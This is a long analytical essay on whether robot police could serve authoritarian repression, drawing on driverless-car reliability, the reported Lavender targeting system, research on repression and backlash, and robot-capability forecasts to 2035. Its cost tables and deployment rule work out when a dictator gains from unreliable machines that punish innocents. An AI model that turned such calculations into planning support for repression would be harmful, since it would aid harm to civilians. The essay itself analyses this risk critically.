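Robots can also improve together. When engineers find a way to stop people from disabling driverless cars with traffic cones, they can update every car overnight, while a police force has to retrain officers one by one. Each attack also gives the engineers video of a weakness, so regular attacks could quite quickly make the machines hard to defeat, if the engineers fix the weaknesses fast.

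Sending robots in groups helps less if a crowd can disable them all in the same way. Suppose a crowd can disable a robot 30% of the time. If five robots fail independently, the chance that at least one keeps working is 99.8%. If the crowd has a trick that works either on all of them or on none, the chance is 70%, the same as for one robot. A government could reduce this risk of correlated failure by buying robots from several makers, but it would then have to maintain several kinds.

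Human police also fail against crowds. Weber describes how, in 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan province began cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. The authorities had watched the rides for weeks with cameras and drones, but the size of the crowds still surprised them, and they abruptly banned the rides. Pei told Cheung that officials in Shanghai lost time in 2022 because the protests began on a Saturday and they had to wait for instructions from Beijing. Robots would not have shortened that wait unless leaders had given the robots standing orders to act.

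Weber does not think robots would save the party from mass unrest, because people are inventive and leaders make bad decisions. Pei estimates that the authorities have about 1% of the population, or 14 million people, on a blacklist, and that raising this to 2% could overwhelm the police state. Software could do much of the extra surveillance, since it can track twice as many phones without twice as many staff, but visiting another 14 million people would still require officers.

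Police seldom defeat a determined crowd by force alone. They usually rely on people's fear of what will happen afterwards, so the comparison with human police favours robots less than it first appears. After the 2022 protests, the Chinese police could use phone records to find protesters one at a time, so they did not need to defeat the crowds in the street. A government that works this way would lose little if its robots failed against a crowd, as long as it had enough officers to make the arrests.

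## Whether repression needs less reliability than a taxi service

When a taxi company makes mistakes, passengers can sue it, regulators can withdraw its permits, and customers can go elsewhere. A government that uses machines against its own population can avoid most of these consequences, so it might accept machines far too unreliable to carry passengers. If so, the years that robotaxi companies spent learning to handle rare situations are a poor guide to how long robot police would take to develop.

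### Why a ruler might accept bad machines

Cruise never recovered after one of its robotaxis dragged a woman 20 feet. A dictator whose robot broke a bystander's leg could refuse to pay compensation, stop newspapers from reporting the injury and return the robot to patrol the next day. He could also write off broken machines, as Ukraine's army does, and keep some human police to send where the robots failed.

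The robots might not even need to punish the right people. Punishment deters opposition as long as opposing the government is clearly more dangerous than staying at home. Suppose a city of a million people has 10,000 active opponents, and machines punish 1,000 people a month.

| Share of punished people who are opponents | An opponent's monthly risk | Anyone else's monthly risk | How many times more dangerous opposition is |
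|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 0.01% | 890 |
| 25% | 2.5% | 0.08% | 33 |
| 1% (random choice) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

Even if three out of four people the machines picked out for punishment were innocent, opposition would still be 33 times as dangerous as obedience. But the table covers only the fear of punishment. The government would also be punishing 750 innocent people a month, and their friends and relatives might become opponents.

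### Lavender and the 10% error rate

The clearest reported case of an army accepting a known error rate comes from +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), which draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They described software called Lavender that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets for bombing.

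Human Rights Watch (2024) explains how such software probably works. Developers give it data about people the army already suspects, and it searches everyone else's data for similar patterns. A book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests some of the patterns, such as sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones. Officers then choose the score above which a person becomes a target.

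According to the magazine's sources, about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the targets Lavender had selected by hand and judged 90% correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. Another said mistakes were "treated statistically."

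If 10% of the 37,000 were marked wrongly, that is 3,700 people. The true share may have been higher, because officers lowered the required score on days when they ran short of targets, and Lavender then marked police and civil defence workers. Checking that the target was a man would not have caught the error when Lavender marked a man because he was using a militant's old phone.

A Waymo car has a crash that injures someone about once in 180,000 rides, so a 10% error rate is about 18,000 times higher. The army also reportedly accepted a much larger harm knowingly. Two of the officers said it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The Israeli human rights organisation Breaking the Silence put the figure at about 15, according to NZ Herald.

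The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify every target. UPI (2024) reported that an army spokesman defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information on 7 April 2024.

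The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of data science described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot check the claim about verification unless the army opens its systems. So the evidence that the army had such a tool is good, but the evidence that officers approved its choices in seconds comes from anonymous witnesses.

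If those witnesses are right, an army short of time accepted a 10% error rate in decisions to kill. If the army is right, it could use imperfect software because people checked the results. Either way, it was fighting an enemy in a territory whose people it did not expect to win over, whereas a dictator has to keep governing the people his machines hurt by mistake.

### When wrong targets create opponents

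The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* (2004) that attacking people for belonging to a group, whatever they have done as individuals, is counterproductive under quite common conditions. Armies do it anyway, he argued, because finding the guilty takes many more resources, though most eventually switch to choosing their victims individually. A cheap police robot with poor judgement would present a government with the same trade-off.

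Such violence can fail because it angers people. It can also fail because, if innocent people get hurt anyway, joining the rebels may be no more dangerous than staying neutral, and the rebels may offer some protection. In the last row of the table above, opponents and everybody else run the same risk.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Russia's war in Chechnya. Between 2000 and 2005, Russian artillery shelled villages almost at random, and villagers often blamed drunken soldiers. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) matched shelled villages with similar unshelled ones to form 159 pairs, and counted rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after the shelling.

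| | Average attacks, 90 days before | Average attacks, 90 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| Similar villages without shelling | 2.15 | 2.05 |

Attacks fell by 0.51 more per village, or 24%, where the Russians had shelled than where they had not. Lyall estimates that the shelling prevented about 81 attacks, with a plausible range of 28 to 136. Shelling by drunken artillery crews is highly indiscriminate, so this supports the view that repression can work without accuracy. But 90 days is a short time, and rebels may have moved to other villages. Lyall considers such movement less of a problem in Chechnya because the rebels mostly organised village by village.

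Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, studied the same war by district and month, and found that the effect of government violence depended on its amount. After a month with no government operations, an average district had fewer than one rebel attack. After a month with 100 operations it had 18, and after 250 operations it again had fewer than one. The average was only 17 operations a month, so the Russians were usually in the range where more violence led to more attacks.

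Zhukov found the same rise and fall in attacks in most of the 71 other countries he examined, but in 4 to 12% of them, depending on the data set, attacks only increased. Governments choose where to use violence, and he could correct for that only statistically.

His explanation also shows why accuracy matters. If three in four rebel bullets hit a government supporter, but only one in four government bullets hits a rebel supporter, the government has to fire three times as many bullets to do equal damage. Inaccurate machines would push a government towards much more violence. Governments with many secret police agencies, and so presumably better information, seemed to reach the turning point at a much lower level of violence.

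Research on protests gives a similar picture. Steinert-Threlkeld, Chan and Joo (2022), in *How State and Protester Violence Affect Protest Dynamics*, used software to estimate violence and crowd size from photographs posted on Twitter in 24 cities. Protests tended to grow the day after mild state violence and to shrink after severe violence. Egypt is one of their examples. In 2011 the authorities met protesters with some violence, and President Hosni Mubarak fell 18 days later. In August 2013 security forces killed at least 1,000 people in one morning at two protest camps, after weaker attempts to end the protests had backfired for six weeks.

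One theory is that people compare the violence of repression with what they expected, and that anger, joy and pride bring more people out while fear keeps them at home. Unreliable robots could easily injure a few people without controlling the street, and this kind of mild violence makes protests grow. A crowd that tipped over a police robot would probably feel joy and pride, which could also bring more people out.

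*Why Do People Join Backlash Protests?* (Aytaç, Schiumerini and Stokes, 2018) describes another possibility, that people learn from the police's behaviour how likely protests are to succeed. If so, robots that failed in public would make the protests look more likely to succeed.

*Backlash* (Ritter, Sun and Tyson, 2025), a wider review still in preliminary draft, is less clear-cut. Of the 58 articles it examined on how protests and attacks respond to repression, about 60% found that repression increased them, and 26% found conditions in which it reduced them. Only nine of the 91 articles in the full review treated the rulers who order repression as separate from the people who carry it out, so this research contains little about what would change if the enforcers could not refuse.

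A government willing to kill a thousand people in a morning probably doesn't need accurate machines, but one that wants to stay in power with less bloodshed does, because moderate violence against the wrong people backfires most often.

### Mistakes against the ruler's own side

A ruler can ignore injuries to people who have no power over him, but machines also make mistakes that affect officials, officers and their families. American soldiers kept the armed SWORDS robots behind sandbags, even though the robots had hurt nobody, because the soldiers would have been closest if something went wrong.

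The timing of failures matters too. Waymo's safety record is an average over all its miles, and a bad day in one city barely changes it. A ruler could put up with robots that often broke down on quiet days, but if they failed on the day a crowd marched on his palace, a good average would be no use to him.

### A rule for when to deploy

One of the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine defended the use of Lavender because checking a junior target was not worth an officer's time, so it was better to live with the errors. A government could reason the same way about robot police and deploy them if

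expected cost of failures < saving on human enforcers

The cost of failures has two parts, one for everyday mistakes and one for an uprising in which the machines all fail together:

cost = encounters × failure rate × cost per failure + chance of an uprising × chance the machines fail in it × loss if they do

All the numbers in this example are invented. A city has 1,000 police robots that each stop 20 people a day, or 7.3 million stops a year. One stop in 10,000 goes badly wrong, or 730 a year. Replacing officers with robots saves $20 million a year.

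In a city where victims can sue, each mistake costs $100,000. In a dictatorship it costs $5,000, for repairs and dealing with angry relatives. The dictator also faces a 2% chance of an uprising each year. If one happens, there is a 10% chance that his robots fail together and he loses power. He values staying in power at $10 billion.

| Situation | Everyday mistakes | Failure in an uprising | Human reserve | Total cost | Saving | Deploy? |
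|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City where victims can sue | $73m | Not counted | None | $73m | $20m | No |
| Dictator who ignores uprisings | $3.65m | Not counted | None | $3.65m | $20m | Yes |
| Dictator who counts uprisings | $3.65m | $20m | None | $23.65m | $20m | No |
| Dictator with 300 officers in reserve | $3.65m | $2m | $9m | $14.65m | $20m | Yes |
| Dictator whose police might refuse | $3.65m | $20m | None | $23.65m | $50m | Yes |

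Lower liability makes less reliable robots worth using. Robots in the first city would have to go wrong less than once in 36,500 stops, while the dictator could accept one failure in 1,825 if he ignored uprisings. He could therefore accept 20 times as many failures, which means he would need about 1.3 fewer of Karpathy's nines. If each nine takes two years, as it roughly did at Tesla, he would get his robots only about two and a half years sooner. If he could accept 1,000 times as many failures, he would get them about six years sooner.

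The risk of a single failure during an uprising tightens the rule again, because it adds $20 million a year to the dictator's expected costs. That is everything the robots save, so he should reject them even if they made no other mistakes. In the example, a reserve of 300 officers solves this problem, because it costs $9 million a year and would rescue him nine times out of ten. But those officers could refuse to act, so he would still depend on human loyalty.

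The last row includes the main reason a ruler might want robots. If his human police would refuse to act in 15% of uprisings, and he would fall when they did, replacing them is worth another $30 million a year. He should then accept robots with a 10% chance of failing. A ruler who trusts his police has much less reason to take that risk.

He would have to guess both percentages. Showing that the robots fail in fewer than 10% of uprisings takes about 30 uprisings without a failure, by the 3/p rule. Exercises would help, but volunteers playing protesters have less reason to search for weak points than real protesters do.

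Mistakes against his own side could also change the result. If one resident in 14 belonged to the ruling party and the 730 mistakes fell at random, about one a week would hit a party member. If each of those mistakes cost him $400,000 in lost support, together they would cancel the $20 million saving. He could order the robots to spare party members, but the robots would have to recognise them reliably, and opponents would try to pass as members.

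### A small staff that the ruler can watch

A ruler could also use robots that people control remotely, an option between human police and robots that act alone. The reader who replied to Roff on Duck of Minerva imagined a small, closely watched staff controlling riot robots from a few distant buildings. Remote driving already works, so a government could try this before anyone had software that could handle rare situations. The reader added that such robots might let a government suppress protests without creating powerful symbols, because commanders with no officers to protect could hold back and use less lethal force.

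Suppose the same 1,000 robots are on duty around the clock. Filling those posts with officers on 40-hour weeks would take about 4,200 people. In the earlier staffing example, 1,000 robots needed 200 operators on duty at a time, or about 840 employees. The ruler then needs the loyalty of about 840 people instead of 4,200.

Operators might also refuse less often. The soldier in Seoul backed down when the woman in front of him asked whether he was ashamed, but an operator in another city could turn off the sound. An officer who used Lavender said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." But Tokson points out that human employees can expose abuses, and operators would have video of everything their robots did.

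If the whole city revolts, every robot faces a crowd at once and needs somebody to steer it all the time. The formula then gives 1,000 operators, even if none of them ever pauses. If the government called in all 840 operators and ran 12-hour shifts, the 420 on duty could steer one robot each. The other 580 robots would have to stand still or do something simple. On the same shifts, the old force of 4,200 could have put 2,100 officers on the streets.

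The ruler would then have only a fifth as many people to keep loyal, but he would also have a fifth as many enforcers on the day he needed them most. Steering all 1,000 robots would take 2,000 operators, most of whom would have little to do for the rest of the year. If they all worked in one building, a strike, a power cut or a crowd at the door could stop the whole force. The arrangement would work better against protests in one district at a time, because the operators would only have to steer the robots there.

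### Which tasks can tolerate failure

Surveillance can work without being very reliable. If ten cameras along a route each miss half the people they should recognise, and the misses are independent, only about one person in 1,000 gets past all ten. Real systems do worse, because a mask might defeat every camera, but people cannot tell which cameras work. Tokson cites early evidence that fewer people protest where public safety agencies have acquired AI surveillance.

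Warning people takes even less reliability. If a robot warns the wrong cyclist, she is annoyed for a moment, and if it breaks down, the street is as it was before the robot arrived.

A machine meant to block access can sometimes do so even when it is broken. Stopped Waymo cars in San Francisco and Baidu cars in Wuhan blocked streets unintentionally. A heavy vehicle parked across a bridge stops cars from crossing even if its software fails, though people on foot can climb around it and the government's own ambulances can't get past. A ruler using such machines mainly needs to prevent failures that let people through, such as a gate that unlocks when it loses power.

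Detaining people is different because failures can hurt even a ruler who does not care about the victims. Suppose an arrest has five steps, from catching an arm to closing a van door. A robot that manages each step 90% of the time would complete only 59% of arrests. In the others, the person might escape in front of a cheering crowd or die in the robot's grip, and either could bring more people onto the streets the next day.

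Identifying people in a crowd is just as demanding. Suppose 100 organisers are among 10,000 demonstrators, and software correctly flags 95% of the organisers but also 1% of everyone else. It would flag 95 organisers and 99 other people, so if robots seized everyone it flagged, more than half of those seized would not be organisers. Better equipment may not fix this. According to Good Authority, another study of Chechnya by Lyall found that Chechen soldiers on the Russian side prevented rebel attacks much better than technically superior Russian troops, partly because they identified insurgents more accurately.

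The same software would be far more useful if officers spent a week checking the 194 names before arresting the organisers at home.

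## How much past robot forecasts should lengthen estimates

People who expect robot police to come later than forecast usually base that view on the record of driverless cars. Other writers have used the same record to predict when AI in general will arrive, and they disagree about how many years it should add to estimates.

### Reasoning from driverless cars to AI

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who worked on it at OpenAI, drew the boldest conclusion in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They list 31 forecasts about self-driving cars made between 1940 and 2023, and mark 27 as too optimistic and four as undecided. Musk made eight of the 31, so the list contains fewer than 27 independent misses.

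They reason that driving is far easier than general intelligence, since even rats and goldfish have learned to drive in a crude way. If driving took decades and about $100 billion, they argue, harder jobs should take longer. But animals' abilities are a poor guide to what is hard for computers, which could do algebra long before they could drive, while rats can't do algebra at all.

Their explanation of the delay is more convincing. A program that plays chess or Go can practise almost for free. AlphaZero, for example, played 44 million games in nine hours. A driverless car has to learn largely on real roads, which takes years and billions of dollars. Teaching a robot to arrest people would be harder still. Car companies can record ordinary drivers all day, but a robot learning to hold a struggling person has to practise on people, and it could injure them.

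"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies ten probabilities to reach an estimate of 0.4%. The slow progress of driverless cars bears mostly on one of them, a 60% chance that somebody invents the necessary algorithms in time. Raising that to 100% would increase the total only to 0.7%. The lowest probability, 16%, is for running such an AI for less than $25 an hour. A ruler who wants robot police doesn't need AI that is cheap enough for every job in the economy, so the 0.4% is almost no guide to when he could have them.

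The economist John Quiggin explained in *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (2021) why he had been too hopeful. He had long argued that transport was stagnating while computing advanced quickly. The successful desert trials, which had solved only the easiest part of the problem, convinced him that advances in computing had finally reached transport. He also disliked driving and was approaching an age at which a self-driving car would be useful. Once he had taken a position, he defended it against the many commenters who doubted it.

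Quiggin's mistake about the desert trials is easy to repeat with police robots. Hangzhou's traffic robots warn cyclists, which is the easiest part of enforcement, and people impressed by them could wrongly conclude that robots will soon make arrests. Wishful thinking affects people who sell robots more than people who fear them, though fear can also make a danger look close. Quiggin's readers could also have become too pessimistic about driverless cars, since Waymo had already been selling driverless rides for over a year when he wrote in December 2021.

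### Christiano's case for a small correction

Paul Christiano, who lost the bet on ten cities, thinks the experience should change people's estimates only a little. His main reason is that driving depends unusually on vigilance. Most driving is easy, but drivers have to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous moments. Most jobs aren't like that, and programmers, for example, can test their code and reconsider it before anybody relies on it.

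Karpathy partly disagrees. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* quotes more of his interview with Patel, in which he said that serious commercial software has the same large gap between demonstration and product, but casual programming doesn't.

Policing is closer to driving than to programming in this respect. Patrols are mostly uneventful, but an officer facing a man who may have a knife has seconds to make an irreversible decision. A car can at least stop when its software's confidence is low, but a robot that stops halfway through an arrest lets the person go. The comparison with driving is weaker for identifying suspects, since officers can check names before they act. Christiano's argument therefore supports a small correction for surveillance and a larger one for physical force.

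He also concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than test scores suggest to an outsider, and that sceptics deserve more trust, but only somewhat more, because a single miss is weak evidence. Suppose someone equally trusts optimists, who give a technology a 60% chance of arriving within seven years, and sceptics, who give it 10%. Their own estimate is 35%. If the technology then misses the date, the odds become 9 to 4 that the sceptics have the better judgement, because they had given a miss a 90% chance and the optimists 40%. For the next technology of this kind, the person's estimate falls to about 25%.

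The 27 missed forecasts should count as a few, because the company heads who made most of them had seen the same kinds of demonstration and were competing for the same investors. If the misses were independent, they would justify lengthening estimates far more.

Christiano also compared insiders' views. In 2016, people who worked on driverless cars were more sceptical than he was. In 2023, he gave a 30% chance that AI could stand in cheaply for any human expert by July 2033, and the researchers he most respected thought this too low. Judged by insiders' views, robots resemble driverless cars more than they resemble AI software. Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, who wrote that robot manipulation now feels the way self-driving cars did in 2015. That year Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving car project, said he was committed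 to making sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence.

### AI forecasts that were too slow

In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) compared the mood of the AI industry in January 2025 with the mood among self-driving companies in 2018. In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans. Lee was excited, having begun to cover self-driving cars closely because he expected large-scale service soon. In October 2026, Waymo's whole fleet was about 6% of that number.

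The comparison shows that a product with a big order and excited insiders may still be far off. But excitement comes before real successes too, and AI software has since improved faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own.

| Who forecast | What they expected | What happened |
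|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 23% on a test of difficult programming problems by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
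| Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The researchers' forecast about mathematics has a delay ratio of about 0.06, far lower than for any robot forecast. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months, a delay ratio of 1 to 3. He also cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast (a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.4) as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people considered extreme.

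Other forecasters did better than Todd's list suggests. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey that forecast AI test scores for the end of 2025 and found that the median forecasts were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though the survey underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or national income by now. AI abilities came early but their economic effects didn't, and a ruler needs working machines on the street rather than high test scores.

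The forecast about software tasks also concerns a success rate of 80%, which is below even the first of Karpathy's nines (90%). The forecast is evidence that AI can do longer tasks, but weak evidence that AI will soon be reliable enough to use force.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's point about practice could explain why AI arrived earlier than forecast in mathematics and programming but later than forecast on the roads. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check an answer quickly and try again, while each attempt on the road takes time and can hurt somebody. If this explanation is right, when robot police arrive depends heavily on whether robots can also practise quickly and safely.

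### Whether software progress reaches robots

Simulation is the obvious way to give robots cheap practice. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) raised the share of a set of simulated robot tasks that a general reasoning model could do from 1.6% to 74.4%, using trial and error alone. Partway through training, the model could do 39% of a group of longer tasks it had never practised, up from 0.4%. The training also carried over to a different robot and to the real world.

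Robots have improved much less at tasks that need two arms. *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) describes a small open model that learned from recordings of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general language model, operating simulated robots. The small model's success at picking up and placing objects rose from 0 to 62%, nearly matching the 67% of GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting. On two-armed tasks, it reached only 8%. In *MESA* (2026), another set of tests, the best model succeeded about half the time, and every model did much worse with unfamiliar categories of object. Handcuffing someone takes two arms, and home searches constantly turn up unfamiliar objects.

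Real robots show the same mixture. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges, such as opening doors and peeling an orange. Only three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done ten of them. But the robots succeeded 52% of the time, usually took four to ten times as long as a person, and had trained on each task beforehand. In January 2026, Holson published a harder list, including making a bed and hammering a nail. More than seven months later, Understanding AI reported that it knew of no announced solution to any task on that list.

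Robots are improving quickly at learning new tasks. In August 2026, Generalist announced a model that could learn a new task from one human demonstration, and Skild AI soon announced something similar for tasks of up to ten minutes. This would be very useful in many factories but less useful for a police robot, because the people it had to hold would move differently from the person in the demonstration.

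Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, found that robots already travel by themselves in paid work, such as delivering food and inspecting remote equipment, while most tasks that involve handling objects remain in the laboratory. They think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without much retraining. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more doubtful about travel, and argues that the software, hardware and data for moving through changing surroundings don't yet exist at scale. Waymo's fleet is a good reason to side with Rivière and Denain about travel on streets, but it doesn't show that robots can manage stairwells.

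Better software also does not solve mechanical problems. Agility Robotics found that, after thousands of steps, some of its robots fell over when they crouched because a circuit board in the leg had flexed until a cable came loose. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for five to 15 minutes before it needs about ten minutes to cool. Keeping one G1 working at a post at all times would therefore take roughly two or three robots.

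A government could at least get the software easily. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) reports that models anyone can download, including Chinese ones, outperformed closed commercial models on one set of robot tests, so a company that refused to sell its model to a dictator would probably not delay him much.

### A forecast for 2035

If someone predicts in 2026 that a city could police its streets without officers by 2035, the delay ratios of past forecasts can be applied to that nine-year estimate.

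| Delay ratio | A past case with a similar ratio | Nine years become | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The FAA's 2014 forecast of small drones | 4.5 years | 2031 |
| 1.4 | Christiano's bet on ten cities | 12.6 years | 2039 |
| 3 | The slowest of the AI company forecasts, by Todd's reckoning | 27 years | 2053 |

The dates span 22 years, even though every row uses the same forecast. The choice of past cases therefore matters more than almost anything the forecaster could learn about a particular robot. The average of the three dates, 2041, is meaningless because they aren't equally likely. The table also leaves out the possibility that the robots never arrive.

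Multiplying an estimate by 1.4 also assumes that forecasters misjudge long periods by the same proportion as short ones, which nobody has shown for robots. The forecaster may already have added a few years because driverless cars were late, in which case multiplying would count the same delay twice.

The 0.5 figure seems the least suitable of the three for streets without officers, because the FAA was forecasting sales of a machine that already flew, while nobody has built a robot that can arrest an unwilling person.

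### Adjusting the date by cause

The ratio of 1.4 is a better starting point, but it includes delays that a state could avoid. Christiano's bet depended on companies spreading to ten cities, so laws and investors, as well as software, affected the outcome. If laws and investors account for a quarter of the 3.6 years that the ratio adds, removing their effect shortens the estimate by 0.9 years.

Accepting 20 times as many failures, as the dictator in the earlier example could, saves about 2.6 more years. Together, the two savings cut the 12.6 years by 3.5, which brings the date back to 2035.

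Deliberate resistance pushes the date later again, because police robots would have to be reliable in their worst situations, not just on average. At Tesla's pace of two years per additional nine of reliability, the date would be 2037 if that takes one more nine, 2039 if it takes two, and 2041 if it takes three.

Nobody knows how many extra nines resistance would require. The calculation also leaves out opposition from the police whose jobs would disappear.

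So a state saves at most a few years by not facing lawsuits, regulators and investors, and resistance could easily cancel that gain. But the adjusted dates all depend on 1.4, which came from a case where the basic skill already existed. Google's cars could drive around a city in 2014, two years before Christiano made his bet.

### No officers, fewer officers, and bounded sites

Estimates for a force with no officers may work better if they start from the first convincing demonstration of a robot making an arrest. Waymo opened to the public 13 years after the 2007 race through streets with traffic. Brooks, quoted in Understanding AI, has rarely seen a technology reach working robots less than ten years after a laboratory demonstration. If a laboratory showed a robot safely detaining an unwilling adult in 2030, these intervals would give an estimate of 2040 to 2043. If faster AI progress halved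 the intervals, the estimate would be 2035 to 2037. No laboratory has demonstrated such a detention yet, and each year past 2030 without one would make these dates a year later.

Factories would then have to build the robots, and Epoch AI points out that this would take time even if robots' abilities jumped overnight. The delay would hardly matter for one city. China has about two million uniformed police, and if one robot working around the clock replaced 4.2 of them, the country would need about 480,000 robots to replace them all. That is roughly 16 months of China's industrial robot installations at the 2025 rate, if its factories could switch to making police robots.

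A smaller force with remote operators could come much sooner. If the forecast for this version is 2030, four years away, the three ratios give 2028, 2032 and 2038. The choice of ratio matters less when the forecast is shorter.

For this version, the size of the remaining force matters more than the date. In the earlier example, 1,000 robots with about 840 operators replaced 4,200 officers, but the robots couldn't arrest anyone. Suppose they stop 20,000 people a day, one stop in 50 leads to an arrest, and each arrest takes two officers three hours. Arrests would then take 2,400 hours of officers' time a day, or 420 officers on 40-hour weeks. Together with the operators, the force would be 1,260 people, 30% of the old one, and it would still be short of operators in an uprising.

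Forecasts for bounded sites have been more accurate than those for city streets. Freeport-McMoRan's conversion of its Bagdad mine had a delay ratio of about 0.8, and Rio Tinto's trucks and trains had ratios of about 2. Applying these ratios to a 2030 forecast for a border strip guarded mainly by machines gives 2029 and 2034.

A prison is harder to automate than a border strip because prisoners can study the same robot every day for years, so the mining ratios are probably too low for prison guards. They are also a poor guide to a city under curfew, which police or soldiers would first have to clear.
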